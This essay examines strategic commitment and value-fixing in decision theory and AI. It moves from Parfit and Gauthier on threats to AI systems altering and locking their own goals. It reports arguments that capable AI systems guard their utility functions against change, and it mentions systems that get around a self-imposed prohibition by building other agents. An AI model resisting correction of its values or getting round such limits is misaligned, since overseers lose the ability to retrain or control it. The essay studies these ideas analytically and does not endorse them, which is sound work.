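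It was rational for the man to take the drug, but while it lasts he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are rational too, since they convince the robber that he is mad. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them would still be rational because it results from a useful disposition. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, and says the man made himself irrational for a good reason.

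Gauthier also argues that people do better if they *believe* it is rational to act on useful dispositions. Parfit answers that a belief can be useful even if it is false. A demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, but the reward would not make the belief true.

### After deterrence has failed

Suppose the leader has made herself willing to retaliate, and the rival has attacked anyway. The attack has done 100 units of harm, and retaliation would add 50. Kavka, Lewis and Parfit hold that she was right to become willing to retaliate but would be wrong to do it. In 1984 Gauthier said that someone in her position should carry out the threat, because the value of her policy had depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit's response is "So what?" He argues that her prospects depended on that willingness before the attack,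 but that this gives her no reason to act on it now.

Gauthier's position is hard to repair. Parfit imagines that he is on a desert island with a man who has a bomb and carries out every threat. To avoid becoming this man's slave, Parfit turns himself into someone who ignores all threats. One day the other man forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that Parfit should refuse and die. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives worse. But the disposition might have saved Parfit's life the year before, and so made his life better on the whole. Gauthier's revised view would then still require him to refuse, even if a rescue party had just landed on the beach.

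Gauthier could say instead that a disposition justifies acts only while it is still useful. Parfit would then be free to hand over the coconut. But the farmer would also be free to break his promise, because trustworthiness stops being useful to him once his own harvest is in.

MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reports a similar objection by Mark Vorobej, who accepted for the sake of argument Gauthier's principle that acts are rational when they come from the best disposition. The best disposition before an attack is a willingness to retaliate, but after the attack it is an unwillingness to do so. On Gauthier's principle, the leader should then switch dispositions and hold back, and both she and her rival can work this out in advance.

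In his 1994 article, Gauthier gave up his defence of such threats and held that it is rational to carry out a commitment only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if he had never made it. The farmer passes this test because he does better by getting help and repaying it than by harvesting alone. The leader fails it because retaliation would bring the total harm to 150, while the worst outcome without the threat would have been an attack that did 100.

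Gauthier still allows some threats. A firm may have a policy of answering every price cut by a rival with one of its own. Answering a particular cut may lose the firm money, but the policy can leave it better off than having no policy. But no policy could make up for carrying out an "apocalyptic threat", his term for a threat that would bring utter disaster on the person who made it if carried out. A rational agent therefore cannot sincerely make one, even if it would very probably work.

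The two sides now largely agree that retaliating would be irrational in the case that matters most. They also agree that a clear-headed agent cannot get the benefit of the threat just by deciding to retaliate. On Kavka's and Parfit's views, the agent can still change itself by some process that does not depend on its believing that retaliation would be rational. The failure of Gauthier's early argument therefore strengthens the case for changing one's values, at least where the threat is extreme and no machine or other person can carry it out.

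### Whether the agent would undo the change

Parfit thinks it is irrational to keep a disposition that has become disastrous if one can get rid of it. As with Jones's anger, a rival has no reason to fear the leader's new willingness to retaliate if she could switch it off after an attack. The change therefore has to be irreversible, at least until the danger is over. The robber gives up because the man can't make himself sane again when he hears the next threat.

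On Gauthier's early view, the change does not have to be irreversible, because the leader would see no reason to return to her old disposition even if she could. But her rival would have to be sure that she accepted Gauthier's theory and would still accept it after her cities were destroyed, which may be no easier to check than whether she desires revenge.

MacIntosh agrees with Gauthier that retaliation can be rational, but only if the leader has changed what she wants. Lewis had already considered this possibility and was not convinced. An intention seems to consist partly of a desire, so anyone who implants an intention to retaliate also implants a desire to retaliate, and acting on the intention satisfies that desire. But if the new desire conflicts with everything else the agent wants, Lewis says, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense.

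MacIntosh answers that the agent has to revise her preferences as a whole. She should come to want as little harm as possible unless someone attacks, and then to want retaliation most of all. Suppose re-education gives her a desire for revenge that counts for 30 units. After an attack, the 50 units of further harm outweigh that desire, and she holds back. If the desire counts for 80 units, she prefers retaliation by 30. She then has no reason to go back to her old values, because she now judges by the new ones.

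If MacIntosh is right, a large enough change of values protects itself, and Parfit's point applies only to smaller ones. But the protection isn't complete. MacIntosh imagines a bystander who offers to carry out the retaliation for the leader if she first becomes a pacifist. By her new values, she should accept. Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that values also drift for no particular reason, for example when people move from one end of politics to the other as they age. A leader who would never choose to give up her desire for revenge might still lose it over twenty years. Fixing the desire would prevent her from either trading it away or losing it through drift.

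### Whose values should judge

MacIntosh says that an agent should always choose by the values it has at the time. On this view, the leader should choose re-education while she has her old values and retaliation once she has her new ones. Miller and colleagues, following Omohundro, likewise have an AI system use its old values to decide whether to adopt new ones. On either account, the leader's old values support a change that may later lead her to do something wrong by those same values.

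Pettigrew doubts that one should always choose by one's present values. He imagines someone who prefers seeing friends and running an evening club to being a parent, but who would come to prefer parenthood after adopting a child. The usual advice to choose what one most prefers doesn't settle which set of preferences to use. Asking which preferences one would prefer to have may not help, because the answer often changes along with the preferences. The leader would have the same trouble, since she might be glad to be vengeful after her re-education.

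Pettigrew himself proposes treating a person as a series of selves and taking a weighted average of what they want. This would undermine deterrence. After an attack, the leader's old values count 50 against retaliation and her new ones count 30 in favour. With equal weights the average is 10 against, so she holds back, and a rival who knew she decided this way would not fear her. To deter him, she has to stop giving weight to her old values.

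Another approach is to choose the best plan now and stick to it whatever one wants later. Pettigrew objects that this would seem to rule out acting on new preferences, and he sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much power. The same objection applies to permanently fixing one's values, since the values of one moment would govern every later choice. The objection is weaker against a change of values that lasts only as long as the threat. Parfit remarks that the man with the safe would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold if his insanity would last for the rest of his life.

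## The case that rivalry would push AI-empowered actors to fix their values

An AI system whose values are stored in code could change them on purpose, without a drug like the one in Parfit's story. Capable AI systems are usually expected to guard their values against any change. The argument that rivals would alter and fix their values to gain an advantage depends on finding exceptions to this expectation.

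### Why an agent guards its goals

An agent that judges a new goal by its old one will usually keep the old one, as the paperclip example showed. Omohundro (2013) expects the same of a robot that wants only to win chess games in *Rational agents have universal drives*. Omohundro calls the utility function the most precious part of a system because damage to it could make everything the system does later work against its present goals.

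The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that the motive to protect one's goals is in a sense more basic than the motive to survive. A program that can copy itself has little reason to care which copy survives, as long as something with its goals does. The motive to protect goals covers only what an agent wants as an end in itself. Any intelligent agent will often change its plans and lesser aims as it learns.

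Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the argument into a proof. At each step their agent chooses an action in the world, *a*, and also the utility function it will have next, *u′*. It predicts how it would behave with *u′* but judges the result by its present utility function, *u*:

value of (*a*, *u′*) = E[*u*(this step) + *γ* × (worth of the later future, by *u*, if the agent acts on *u′*)]

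Here E is the expected value, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. An agent that acts on some other goal can at best do as well, judged by *u*, as one that acts on *u*. The agent therefore never gains by changing its goals, and it will make only harmless changes.

This holds only if the agent has the right design. Suppose a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum whatever happens. If it scores each future by the goals it will have by then, it will use the bug and stop caring about chess. If it fails to foresee that new goals would change its behaviour, it will be indifferent to changing them and might do so by accident.

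In their proof, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent's actions in the world can affect what it observes next, but that changes to its own goals cannot. They consider this reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. The assumption fails if a rival can see inside the agent and responds to changes in its goals.

Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide. Ann would get $50 with her present values, but she is thinking of making herself hate any share under $80. If Ben's offer can't depend on the change, he still offers $50. She refuses it and, by her old values, has lost $50. But suppose there is a probability *p* that Ben sees the change and gives way. Ann then gets 80*p* dollars on average, so she should change her values only if *p* is greater than 5/8, which makes that average more than $50.

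### The exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allow

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 lecture, lists three cases in which an AI system would alter its utility function. Two are obscure. A system might have a goal that refers to its own utility function, such as wanting the one stored inside it to have the value zero. Or it might be short of memory and delete parts of the function that it never expected to use. In the remaining case, which Miller and colleagues later took up, a system adds a desire for revenge to deter attackers. Omohundro credits this case to the researcher Carl Shulman.

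Bostrom has a similar list but says more about other agents. If others can perceive an agent's goals, the agent may want to change them to make a better impression. In his example, an agent that would otherwise miss a good deal could make keeping its past commitments a final goal, and let its partner verify that it had done so. Two agents that could both do this could enforce deals without a court. Others may also have preferences about the agent's goals, which gives it a reason to change those goals to please or frustrate them.

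An agent may also change its goals because someone stronger demands it. Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a company's products. A system that had lost a war would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed, and one caught committing crimes might agree to value obeying the law to stay out of prison. In each case, the other side benefits from the system's ability to change. A system that had visibly fixed its values could not give in, so a rival would have less reason to make the demand. This gives an agent a reason to fix the values it already has, but a victor who can't convert the loser may decide to destroy it.

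Omohundro treats all these situations as rare. Bostrom is less sure, and says that other superintelligent agents complicate the question in ways nobody yet fully understands.

### When a change of values pays

Miller and colleagues think a vast number of situations meet their three conditions for a change of values. The change must serve the agent's old values, the agent must care how others treat it, and others must be able to see at least part of what it values.

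They also ask why an agent doesn't keep its old values and just behave differently, if the new behaviour is better by those old values. They answer with a villain who points a gun at someone and has a scanner that reads utility functions. He will shoot unless the scanner shows that his victim's utility function has changed, so behaving differently isn't enough. Ben is a milder version of the villain, since he gives way because of what he sees in Ann. If she waited to prove her firmness by refusing an offer, she would already have lost the money.

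Miller and colleagues make no firm prediction about bargaining in general, because the range of possible negotiations is too large for them to tell which changes an AI system would choose.

Their more specific example is blackmail, which works when the victim believes he will be harmed if he refuses to pay but not if he pays. A system could publicly give itself a strong dislike of ever paying, and blackmailers who believed the dislike was real would leave it alone. But a blackmailer could use the same technique to make his threats believable, so the technology would help both attackers and victims.

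Blackmail is also hard to define. Ann's threat to wreck the deal unless she gets $80 has the same form as a barista's refusal to hand over a latte unless the customer pays $3.95, and a system that hated giving in to any demand of that form could not buy coffee. The system might also want to remain able to bribe some of its enemies into becoming allies. Someone would have to write a definition that separated these cases, and if the new value was fixed, any mistake in the definition would be permanent.

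Some threats work on an agent because it takes small probabilities seriously. In the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a small sum and threatens a disaster that he almost certainly can't cause. An agent that goes by expected value will pay him $1 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a disaster that would cost it more than a trillion dollars. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could stop caring about the unlikely disasters used in such threats, or come to value revenge on anyone who makes such a threat.

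An agent could even get its enemies to help it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser expects to meet agents that will want to hurt it, so it visibly makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips out of spite, which increases the total number of paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

### When not binding oneself looks suspicious

Miller and colleagues also argue that once agents can bind themselves, choosing not to will put them at a disadvantage. They imagine a spell that forces its caster to tell the truth. Everyone can recognise the spell, and casting it has some downside. Before a first date, a criminal trial or a business negotiation, people would distrust anyone who hadn't cast it. At present, people learn little from a firm's failure to prove its honesty, because no firm can prove it conclusively. If AI systems could visibly give themselves a dislike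 of lying, people would assume that any system that hadn't done so was dishonest.

If this is right, even actors who would rather keep their values open would face pressure to fix them. A government might leave the values of its AI systems changeable because it was still unsure what it wanted. A rival could easily conclude that the government was leaving itself a way out of its agreements.

The inference is only as good as the rival's reasons for drawing it. If the change is cheap and everyone knows that the government could make it, holding back does look bad. If the change is expensive or dangerous, careful and honest governments will hold back too, and the rival learns little. The spell also concerns honesty alone. A government could answer the suspicion by fixing its dislike of lying and leaving everything else open. (Miller and colleagues do not think honesty always pays, and give an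 example about the defence of a castle in which an agent does better if it can still lie.)

### Protecting the original goal

An agent that changes its values once may change them again, and the second change can defeat the purpose of the first. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with two AI systems, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. To make their alliance trustworthy, each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to each product. Each expects this to result in more of its own product. They then meet a powerful system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values.

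Suppose each would have made 40 million of its own product without the alliance. War would leave them with a total of 20 million paperclips and 20 million thumbtacks. Peace on the newcomer's terms would bring 150 million thumbtacks and no paperclips. They give each product half the weight, so war is worth 20 million to them and peace is worth 75 million, and they accept the terms. The system that began by wanting only paperclips now hates them. It agreed to every step, but the result is close to the worst possible by its original goal.

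To prevent this, it should have added a clause to its first change barring any later change that was worse by its original goal. It would then have rejected the newcomer's terms, because 20 million paperclips are better than none. It would have adopted a new value and fixed a limit on later changes at the same time. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system might add such a clause every time it altered its values.

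The clause does not suit every partner. A clause that only blocks later changes should reassure the thumbtack maker, since it makes the new values more stable. But a clause that let the system return to paperclips whenever that was profitable would destroy the trust that the change was meant to create. Miller and colleagues add that the altered system has reason to distrust its past self. Because it no longer wants its old goals back, it will use resources to search for any hidden mechanism that might restore them, which reduces what it gains from changing.

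Writing a prohibition into a system also doesn't guarantee that it will last. Omohundro considers giving an AI system a revulsion at altering its own code. He expects that the system would look for ways around the revulsion, perhaps by building other agents to do what the revulsion stops it from doing itself. This danger arises when the rest of the system's goals favour the change. MacIntosh's answer to Lewis, that an agent should revise its preferences as a whole, would help here too, because the agent would then have no goals that favoured getting around the prohibition. But revising all of an agent's preferences is much more demanding than adding one term about shares under $80.

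### Racing to commit first

If Ann benefits from changing her values, Ben would have benefited from changing his, and whoever does it first gets the larger share. In *The Commitment Races problem*, a post on an online forum about AI risk, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that this could push AI systems to bind themselves much too early. He describes his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held.

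Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They don't care how the present situation came about, even if someone created it by behaving badly. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If one throws his steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve or crash.

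An agent is first in this sense if it commits before learning about its rival's commitment, and it matters little which commitment came earlier in time. If an agent binds itself before thinking about its rival, the rival's actions can't influence it. Each agent gains by committing before it knows enough, though both would do better if they both waited and learned more.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early on to resist and heavily punish bullies, but have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. He mentions two of the rules economists have for dividing gains fairly. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide, but Ben has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky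 solution gives each two-thirds of their maximum, which is $66.67 of $100 for Ann and $33.33 of $50 for Ben. If Ann has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben to the Nash solution, their demands add up to $116.67. Each sees the other as a bully, although neither set out to take more than a fair share.

People rarely make brutal threats, and even more rarely fight over them. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AI systems might be worse. Few people can commit to something for life at will, but an AI system might only have to change its code. It may also find it easier to make its commitments believable, be harder to punish, and have less need to protect its reputation. People do make and fight over such threats where no authority stands above them. He also mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have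 gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to do it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how AI systems might harm people through their dealings with one another, says that the ability to commit, used carefully, generally makes an agent more powerful. It also says that when several agents have this ability, they may race to make commitments that turn out to be incompatible.

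Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, objected in the comments that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he must share $10 with another person, considers $5 each fair, and learns that the other person has committed to take $6 or nothing. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, and so would gain nothing from the demand, however early they committed to it.

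Under the same policy, Ben agrees to Ann's demand for $80 slightly less than 5/8 of the time. As shown above, Ann needed a 5/8 chance of success for changing her values to be worthwhile, so if she expects this policy, she will leave them alone. If she makes the demand anyway, Ben gets about $12.50 on average by sometimes refusing, when he could get $20 by giving in. He accepts this loss so that people like Ann have no reason to make such demands.

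Kokotajlo replied that he mostly agreed. Someone who turns down money to avoid rewarding a demand is not choosing by consequences in the narrow sense he had in mind, and he expected properly rational agents to handle these cases well. He was worried about the AI systems people will actually build. Under standard theories of rationality, an agent should make the best response to whatever others do. Designers might build an AI system to reason like that, or it might pick up the habit while still immature. By the time it was capable of better reasoning, it could already be caught in a race.

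Other commenters doubted the policy itself, because an opponent could bind itself to punish Ben for his idea of a fair share and so give him a reason to adopt a different one. Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would not reward such attempts. He may be right, but nobody in the exchange proved that all capable agents would arrive at the same rule, and the commenters could not agree on one. Another commenter suggested a simpler defence. A driver in Chicken could wear a blindfold, since throwing out a steering wheel has no effect on someone who can't see it. Kokotajlo thought that races to commit could still happen, since each driver would have to guess whether the other was wearing a blindfold.

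Yudkowsky's policy, if it works, removes the gain from fixing one's values to take more than a fair share, but one can still gain by fixing them to refuse less than that. Once Ann has committed herself, Ben is better off with $20 than with nothing, but the policy works only if she believes he will still refuse about three times in eight. He might refuse because of his theory of rational choice, as Gauthier's farmer keeps his promise, or because he has given himself a dislike of being exploited. Later in the discussion, Kokotajlo considered a similar agent, which assigns huge negative utility to being exploited, and noted that it would need a good way of recognising exploitation.

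### When competition selects the values

Miller and colleagues take their argument furthest for what they call a hyper-competitive environment, in which many AI systems compete for the resources they need to survive. The systems all have the same technology and do not coordinate to limit the competition, and any system that falls slightly behind its neighbours dies.

Suppose that each day every system plays a game with another chosen at random, and the pair can cooperate only if their values show that they will. Let *p* be the share of a system's utility function devoted to influencing other agents, leaving 1 − *p* for its original goals. A system with a higher *p* gains more resources. Someone looking for an ally will prefer Cindy, who gives 51 per cent of her concern to not betraying her friends, to Bill, who gives 50 per cent. A system at 50 per cent therefore loses to one at 51, which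 loses to one at 52, and *p* rises towards 1.

Miller and colleagues compare this rivalry to a city facing famine. The wizard Voldemort offers to free 70 per cent of the people from the need to eat, and will choose those who mutilate themselves the most. As long as survival is much better than death, people about to miss out would hurt themselves a little more, so the competition continues until survival is barely better than death. In the same way, AI systems would give up nearly everything they cared about to survive. If one set of values were best for survival, all the survivors would end up with nearly the same values. A former paperclip maximiser would probably keep a little concern for paperclips because of the clause that protects its original goal.

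Miller and colleagues stress that this convergence might not happen. One set of values could be best near a black hole and another in empty space. The best values could also depend on which values others hold. Aggressive systems do well among passive ones but ruin each other, so a population might settle into a mixture of the two.

The conditions are also very demanding. Large firms and states often survive for a long time while doing somewhat worse than their neighbours, and they do make agreements. AI systems could likewise agree to cap *p*, though each might cheat by showing one neighbour a value that it hid from the rest. Even if all the conditions hold, the argument supports adopting new values more clearly than fixing them. A system that had fixed *p* at 50 per cent would lose to one that could still move to 51. Fixing its values would be safe only when no further change could bring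 an advantage.

Competition could also select values that nobody chose for strategic reasons. In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk about the long-term future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes competition that leaves everyone worse off from competition in which some values have an advantage. An arms race is the first kind, and all sides would welcome an agreement to stop if they could rely on it. Kokotajlo's race is also the first kind, since both systems would do better if they took longer to think.

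Agreement helps much less when some values have a built-in advantage. Carlsmith thinks that the strategy-stealing assumption, named by the researcher Paul Christiano, may well be false. It holds that no values have such an advantage, because an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain power and then use the power differently. Carlsmith imagines agents he calls locusts, which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would not copy that, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. Nobody could persuade the locust to slow down, because it values the burning itself.

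Carlsmith lists less exotic advantages, such as being willing to lie, having no fragile human beings to protect, and not stopping to ask whether one is making a mistake. An agent that values power for its own sake may also do better than one that values it only as a means. If he is right, a ruler might hold competitive values out of conviction and win because of them, while rivals who had never thought about strategy disappeared.

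One item on the list counts against fixing values. Agents who don't mind if their values drift can save the resources that others use to prevent it. Competition would favour fixed values only if the better terms they brought were worth more than those resources.

Carlsmith believes that the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least enough to stop anything like locusts from taking over. This restraint also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to forbid certain values could be tyrannical or could stop the world from learning anything new. A commenter on the talk thought locusts were less of a danger than they sound. He thought there was about an 80 per cent chance that defence is easier than attack in space, and so estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value.

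### From AI systems to rulers and states

Most of these arguments concern AI systems with goals of their own. But a ruler or state served by AI also has rivals who can hurt it, and no court can force states to keep their word. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the stakes may be too high for reputation to restrain anyone, and Kokotajlo expects a race in such circumstances. With strong self-modification, a ruler could do to his own mind what Ann does to hers. Even without it, he could put values into the AI systems that negotiate or fight for him. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) deals with one such change, which is to give an extra goal to an AI delegate built on a language model. This works only if the other side trusts that the delegate has the goal.

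The comparison is weakest where power is divided. Miller and colleagues' agent has a single utility function and can rewrite it, whereas a government contains ministers, generals, judges and legislators who want different things. If a president came to hate every concession, her cabinet might overrule her or her successor might concede, and a rival who knew this would wait for that to happen. Fixing a state's values would require fixing the values of everybody who could change its course, or taking away their power to do so. AI could make it easier to take away that power, because a ruler whose army and civil service consisted of obedient AI systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people. The argument therefore applies much better to a dictator with such systems than to a democracy.

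People also have only slow and crude ways to change their own values. Re-education like that in Kavka's example might take a ruler years, which would give a rival plenty of time to respond before it was finished. In a race, an actor who can acquire a desire for revenge in an afternoon will beat one who needs ten years to do so.

The chess robot also has an advantage over people. It knows exactly what it wants, so by its own standards it loses nothing if it can never want anything but chess. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know precisely what they value. A ruler who fixed his values would lock in any mistakes he had made about them, so he would need a larger strategic gain to make it worthwhile.

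*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of open questions for economists, asks whether AI agents will let people alter the agents' preferences. If agents resist changes to their goals, as Omohundro and Bostrom expect, a government would find it easy to keep an AI system's values fixed but could find it very hard to replace them. A government that wanted a vengeful negotiator would then do better to build a new system than to convert the one it had.

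## The opposing case that binding actions or delegates is enough

A government can build a vengeful AI negotiator without becoming vengeful itself. It keeps its existing goals and stays free to change its mind about everything the negotiator doesn't handle. If its rivals believe the negotiator will retaliate, the government gets much of the benefit of fixing its own values and gives up far less.

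Schelling described delegates of this kind in 1960. Extortionists send thugs or sadists to collect their money, and a state may deliberately give authority to a commander whose motives are well known. A thug will carry out a threat even once it has failed, when the person who made it might shrink from doing so. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a paper on game theory, gives other examples, such as lawyers who represent buyers and agents who represent athletes. Someone who gives an agent irreversible instructions to do something has committed himself to it.

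### Managers who want more than profit

The economist John Vickers applied Schelling's remark to companies in 1985. His article, reprinted as *Delegation and the theory of the firm* (1989), considers a monopolist and a newcomer thinking of entering its market. The newcomer will make money only if the monopolist doesn't fight. Once the newcomer has entered, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so the newcomer can safely enter if the monopolist cares only about profit. But if the owners have hired a manager who cares more about dominating the market, he will fight, so the newcomer stays out. The owners then earn more than they would have with a manager who wanted only profit.

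Delegation can also help a firm against an established rival. Suppose two firms make *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub> units of the same product, and the price minus the cost of a unit is 12 − *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>. Each firm decides how much to make without seeing the other's decision. Firm 1's profit, *q*<sub>1</sub> × (12 − *q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>2</sub>), is highest when *q*<sub>1</sub> = (12 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)/2. The same reasoning applies to firm 2, so each firm makes 4 units and earns 4 on each, for a profit of 16.

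Now the owner of firm 1 hires a manager and openly ties his pay to the firm's profit plus 3 for every unit sold. (The pay itself is small enough to ignore.) The manager will make (15 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)/2 units, which is 1.5 more than the owner would choose. Firm 2 sees the contract, expects firm 1 to make more and cuts back. Firm 1 makes 6 units and firm 2 makes 3. Although each unit earns only 3, firm 1's profit rises to 18, while firm 2's falls to 9.

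Firm 2's owner can hire a manager too. When each owner offers the bonus that is best for him given the other's offer, both pay 2.4 per unit. Each firm then makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52.

| | Output of each firm | Earned per unit | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither delegates** | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| **Only firm 1 delegates** | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| **Both delegate** | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

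Both owners would have been better off if neither had hired a manager. But an owner who now went back to maximising profit while the other kept his manager would earn only 10.24. An owner gives up less by delegating than by changing his own values, but delegation can still draw both sides into a contest that leaves them worse off.

Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, who published a similar model in 1987, found that the effect of using managers depends on how the firms compete. If the firms set prices instead of quantities, each owner wants a manager who is slower to cut prices than the owner would be, and both firms earn more than they would without managers. They later showed with Ehud Kalai that delegates can make many other outcomes stable in a game that people play only once.

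It is less clear that owners choose managers' pay for these reasons. *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested a version of the theory in which owners reward or penalise managers for sales, depending on the market. The estimates did not confirm the predictions, and the effect of sales on pay varied a good deal between firms and industries.

### Secret contracts

Firm 2 cut its output because it had seen the contract. If the owner of firm 1 could change the contract in private, he would have a reason to do so. With firm 2 making 3 units, he would earn the most by making 4.5, which would bring him 20.25 instead of 18. He would therefore drop the bonus and let the manager maximise profit. Firm 2's owner can work this out, so he doesn't cut back in the first place, and both firms make 4 units again. (If both owners have managers, secrecy does them a favour, since they each earn 16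 instead of 11.52.)

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, shows that a secret contract cannot commit an owner if everyone knows that some contract would solve the usual problems of getting a manager to do what the owner wants, and if the owner and manager feel the same way about income and effort. When these conditions fail, a secret contract may work as a commitment. Suppose a manager is much more afraid of losses than the owner, and paying him enough to overcome this would be too expensive. A rival who knows what the manager is like can then predict, without having read the contract, that the firm will be cautious.

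The same is true of Schelling's commander. Nobody outside the government has seen his orders, but his enemies know what sort of man he is. A state can therefore gain credibility from a delegate's character even when his instructions are secret, as long as it can't easily replace him.

### What AI could add

Owners and managers can rely on courts to enforce their contracts, but states have no court above them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers how AI might help states make binding agreements anyway. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a lead so large that they could take nearly all future resources, leaving the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Both powers value resources by their order of magnitude, so 10,000 units are worth 4 to them and 1 is worth nothing. The gamble is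 therefore worth 2 on average, the same as 100 units for certain. If they agreed to split the resources evenly, each would get 5,000 units, worth about 3.7.

Both therefore have a strong reason to agree while they don't know who will win. But if one later became sure of winning, it could break the agreement and take all 10,000.

Forethought suggests that each power could install AI-controlled systems that would damage that power itself if it broke the deal. This is Schelling's side bet on the house at the scale of a state, except that a machine replaces the third party, whom the seller could pay off. On the figures above, the damage would have to exceed 5,000 units. If the system would leave the offender with only 1 unit, it wouldn't have to be reliable. If it works with probability *q*, breaking the deal is worth 4 × (1 − *q*), which is less than the 3.7 from keeping it if *q* is above about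 8 per cent. The threshold is this low only if a power with 5,000 units gains little by doubling them. For a ruler who valued every unit equally, *q* would have to be about one half.

Each power could also authorize AI systems to retaliate if the other broke the deal, even when doing so no longer made sense. Forethought expects such systems to be far less crude than a nuclear doomsday machine, because they could answer a small breach with a small response. A ruler who installed such a system could remain as forgiving as before. But the other power would have to know what the system would really do, which Forethought warns could be difficult to verify.

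The two powers could instead build a military force together to enforce the deal. It would be strong enough to deter either of them and controlled by AI systems bound to the deal's terms. Nobody has managed to create a world police force like this, partly because any force that could punish a great power would be very valuable to whoever captured it. Forethought thinks an AI-controlled force might avoid this problem, since both sides would help design its motives and could in principle make them tamper-proof and easy to check. The powers could also merge some of their functions, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, so that each depends on the other.

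Some of the options use existing tools, such as treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that each country remained exposed to the other's retaliation and had less to gain from attacking. Forethought imagines that two powers could similarly agree to grow at the same pace and to retaliate against small breaches. Each would have to see what the other was doing and care enough about the future. The agreement would fail if a single breach could be decisive, or if one side could secretly build what it needed to break away. A treaty can also be easy to leave, as when the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002.

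An agreement could also be temporary. The powers might divide only the resources they could use in the next 20 years, and commit to negotiating again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. A time limit reduces the damage from a bad deal and leaves both sides room to learn, which permanently fixed values would not do. But whoever is stronger when the talks resume will get better terms, so both sides may race to build power before then, and the first agreement could collapse.

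Forethought is unsure whether an agreement with such high stakes could hold, but is more hopeful than not. It also notes that leaders might find the best methods too strange or untested to use.

An AI delegate could also be steadier than a person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. Digital error correction would preserve the description of the goal exactly. If some of the AI systems drifted as they learned, the institution could start a fresh copy with the original values and ask it to judge difficult cases, or take a majority vote among many copies. A ruler trying to keep his own mind fixed would have no such backups. But the institution would need AI systems that reliably have the goals their builders intended. Nobody yet knows how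 to guarantee that, though Finnveden and colleagues suspect that people could solve the problem with enough time and effort.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

People often cite a Soviet system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, as a real example of a machine that would retaliate without human approval. Some of the system certainly existed, but the people who knew most about it disagreed on whether it was ever automatic.

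In October 1993, the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair described the system to American readers in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993). In his account, the Soviet general staff would activate it in a crisis by sending part of the launch codes to a radio station near Moscow. If the station's equipment then lost contact with the general staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, it would put together a launch order. Special rockets would take off and broadcast the order to nuclear missiles across the Soviet Union, which would launch without any action by their crews. Blair thought the station needed only a small team to carry out mechanical procedures. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test in which one of these rockets relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan.

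The test shows that the relay worked, but not that a machine could have given the order. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, maintains that Perimeter is a communication system and that the Soviet Union never built an automatic trigger. His evidence in the Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) includes an internal Communist Party document from 1985. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained there that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliation system, which leaders could switch on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary".

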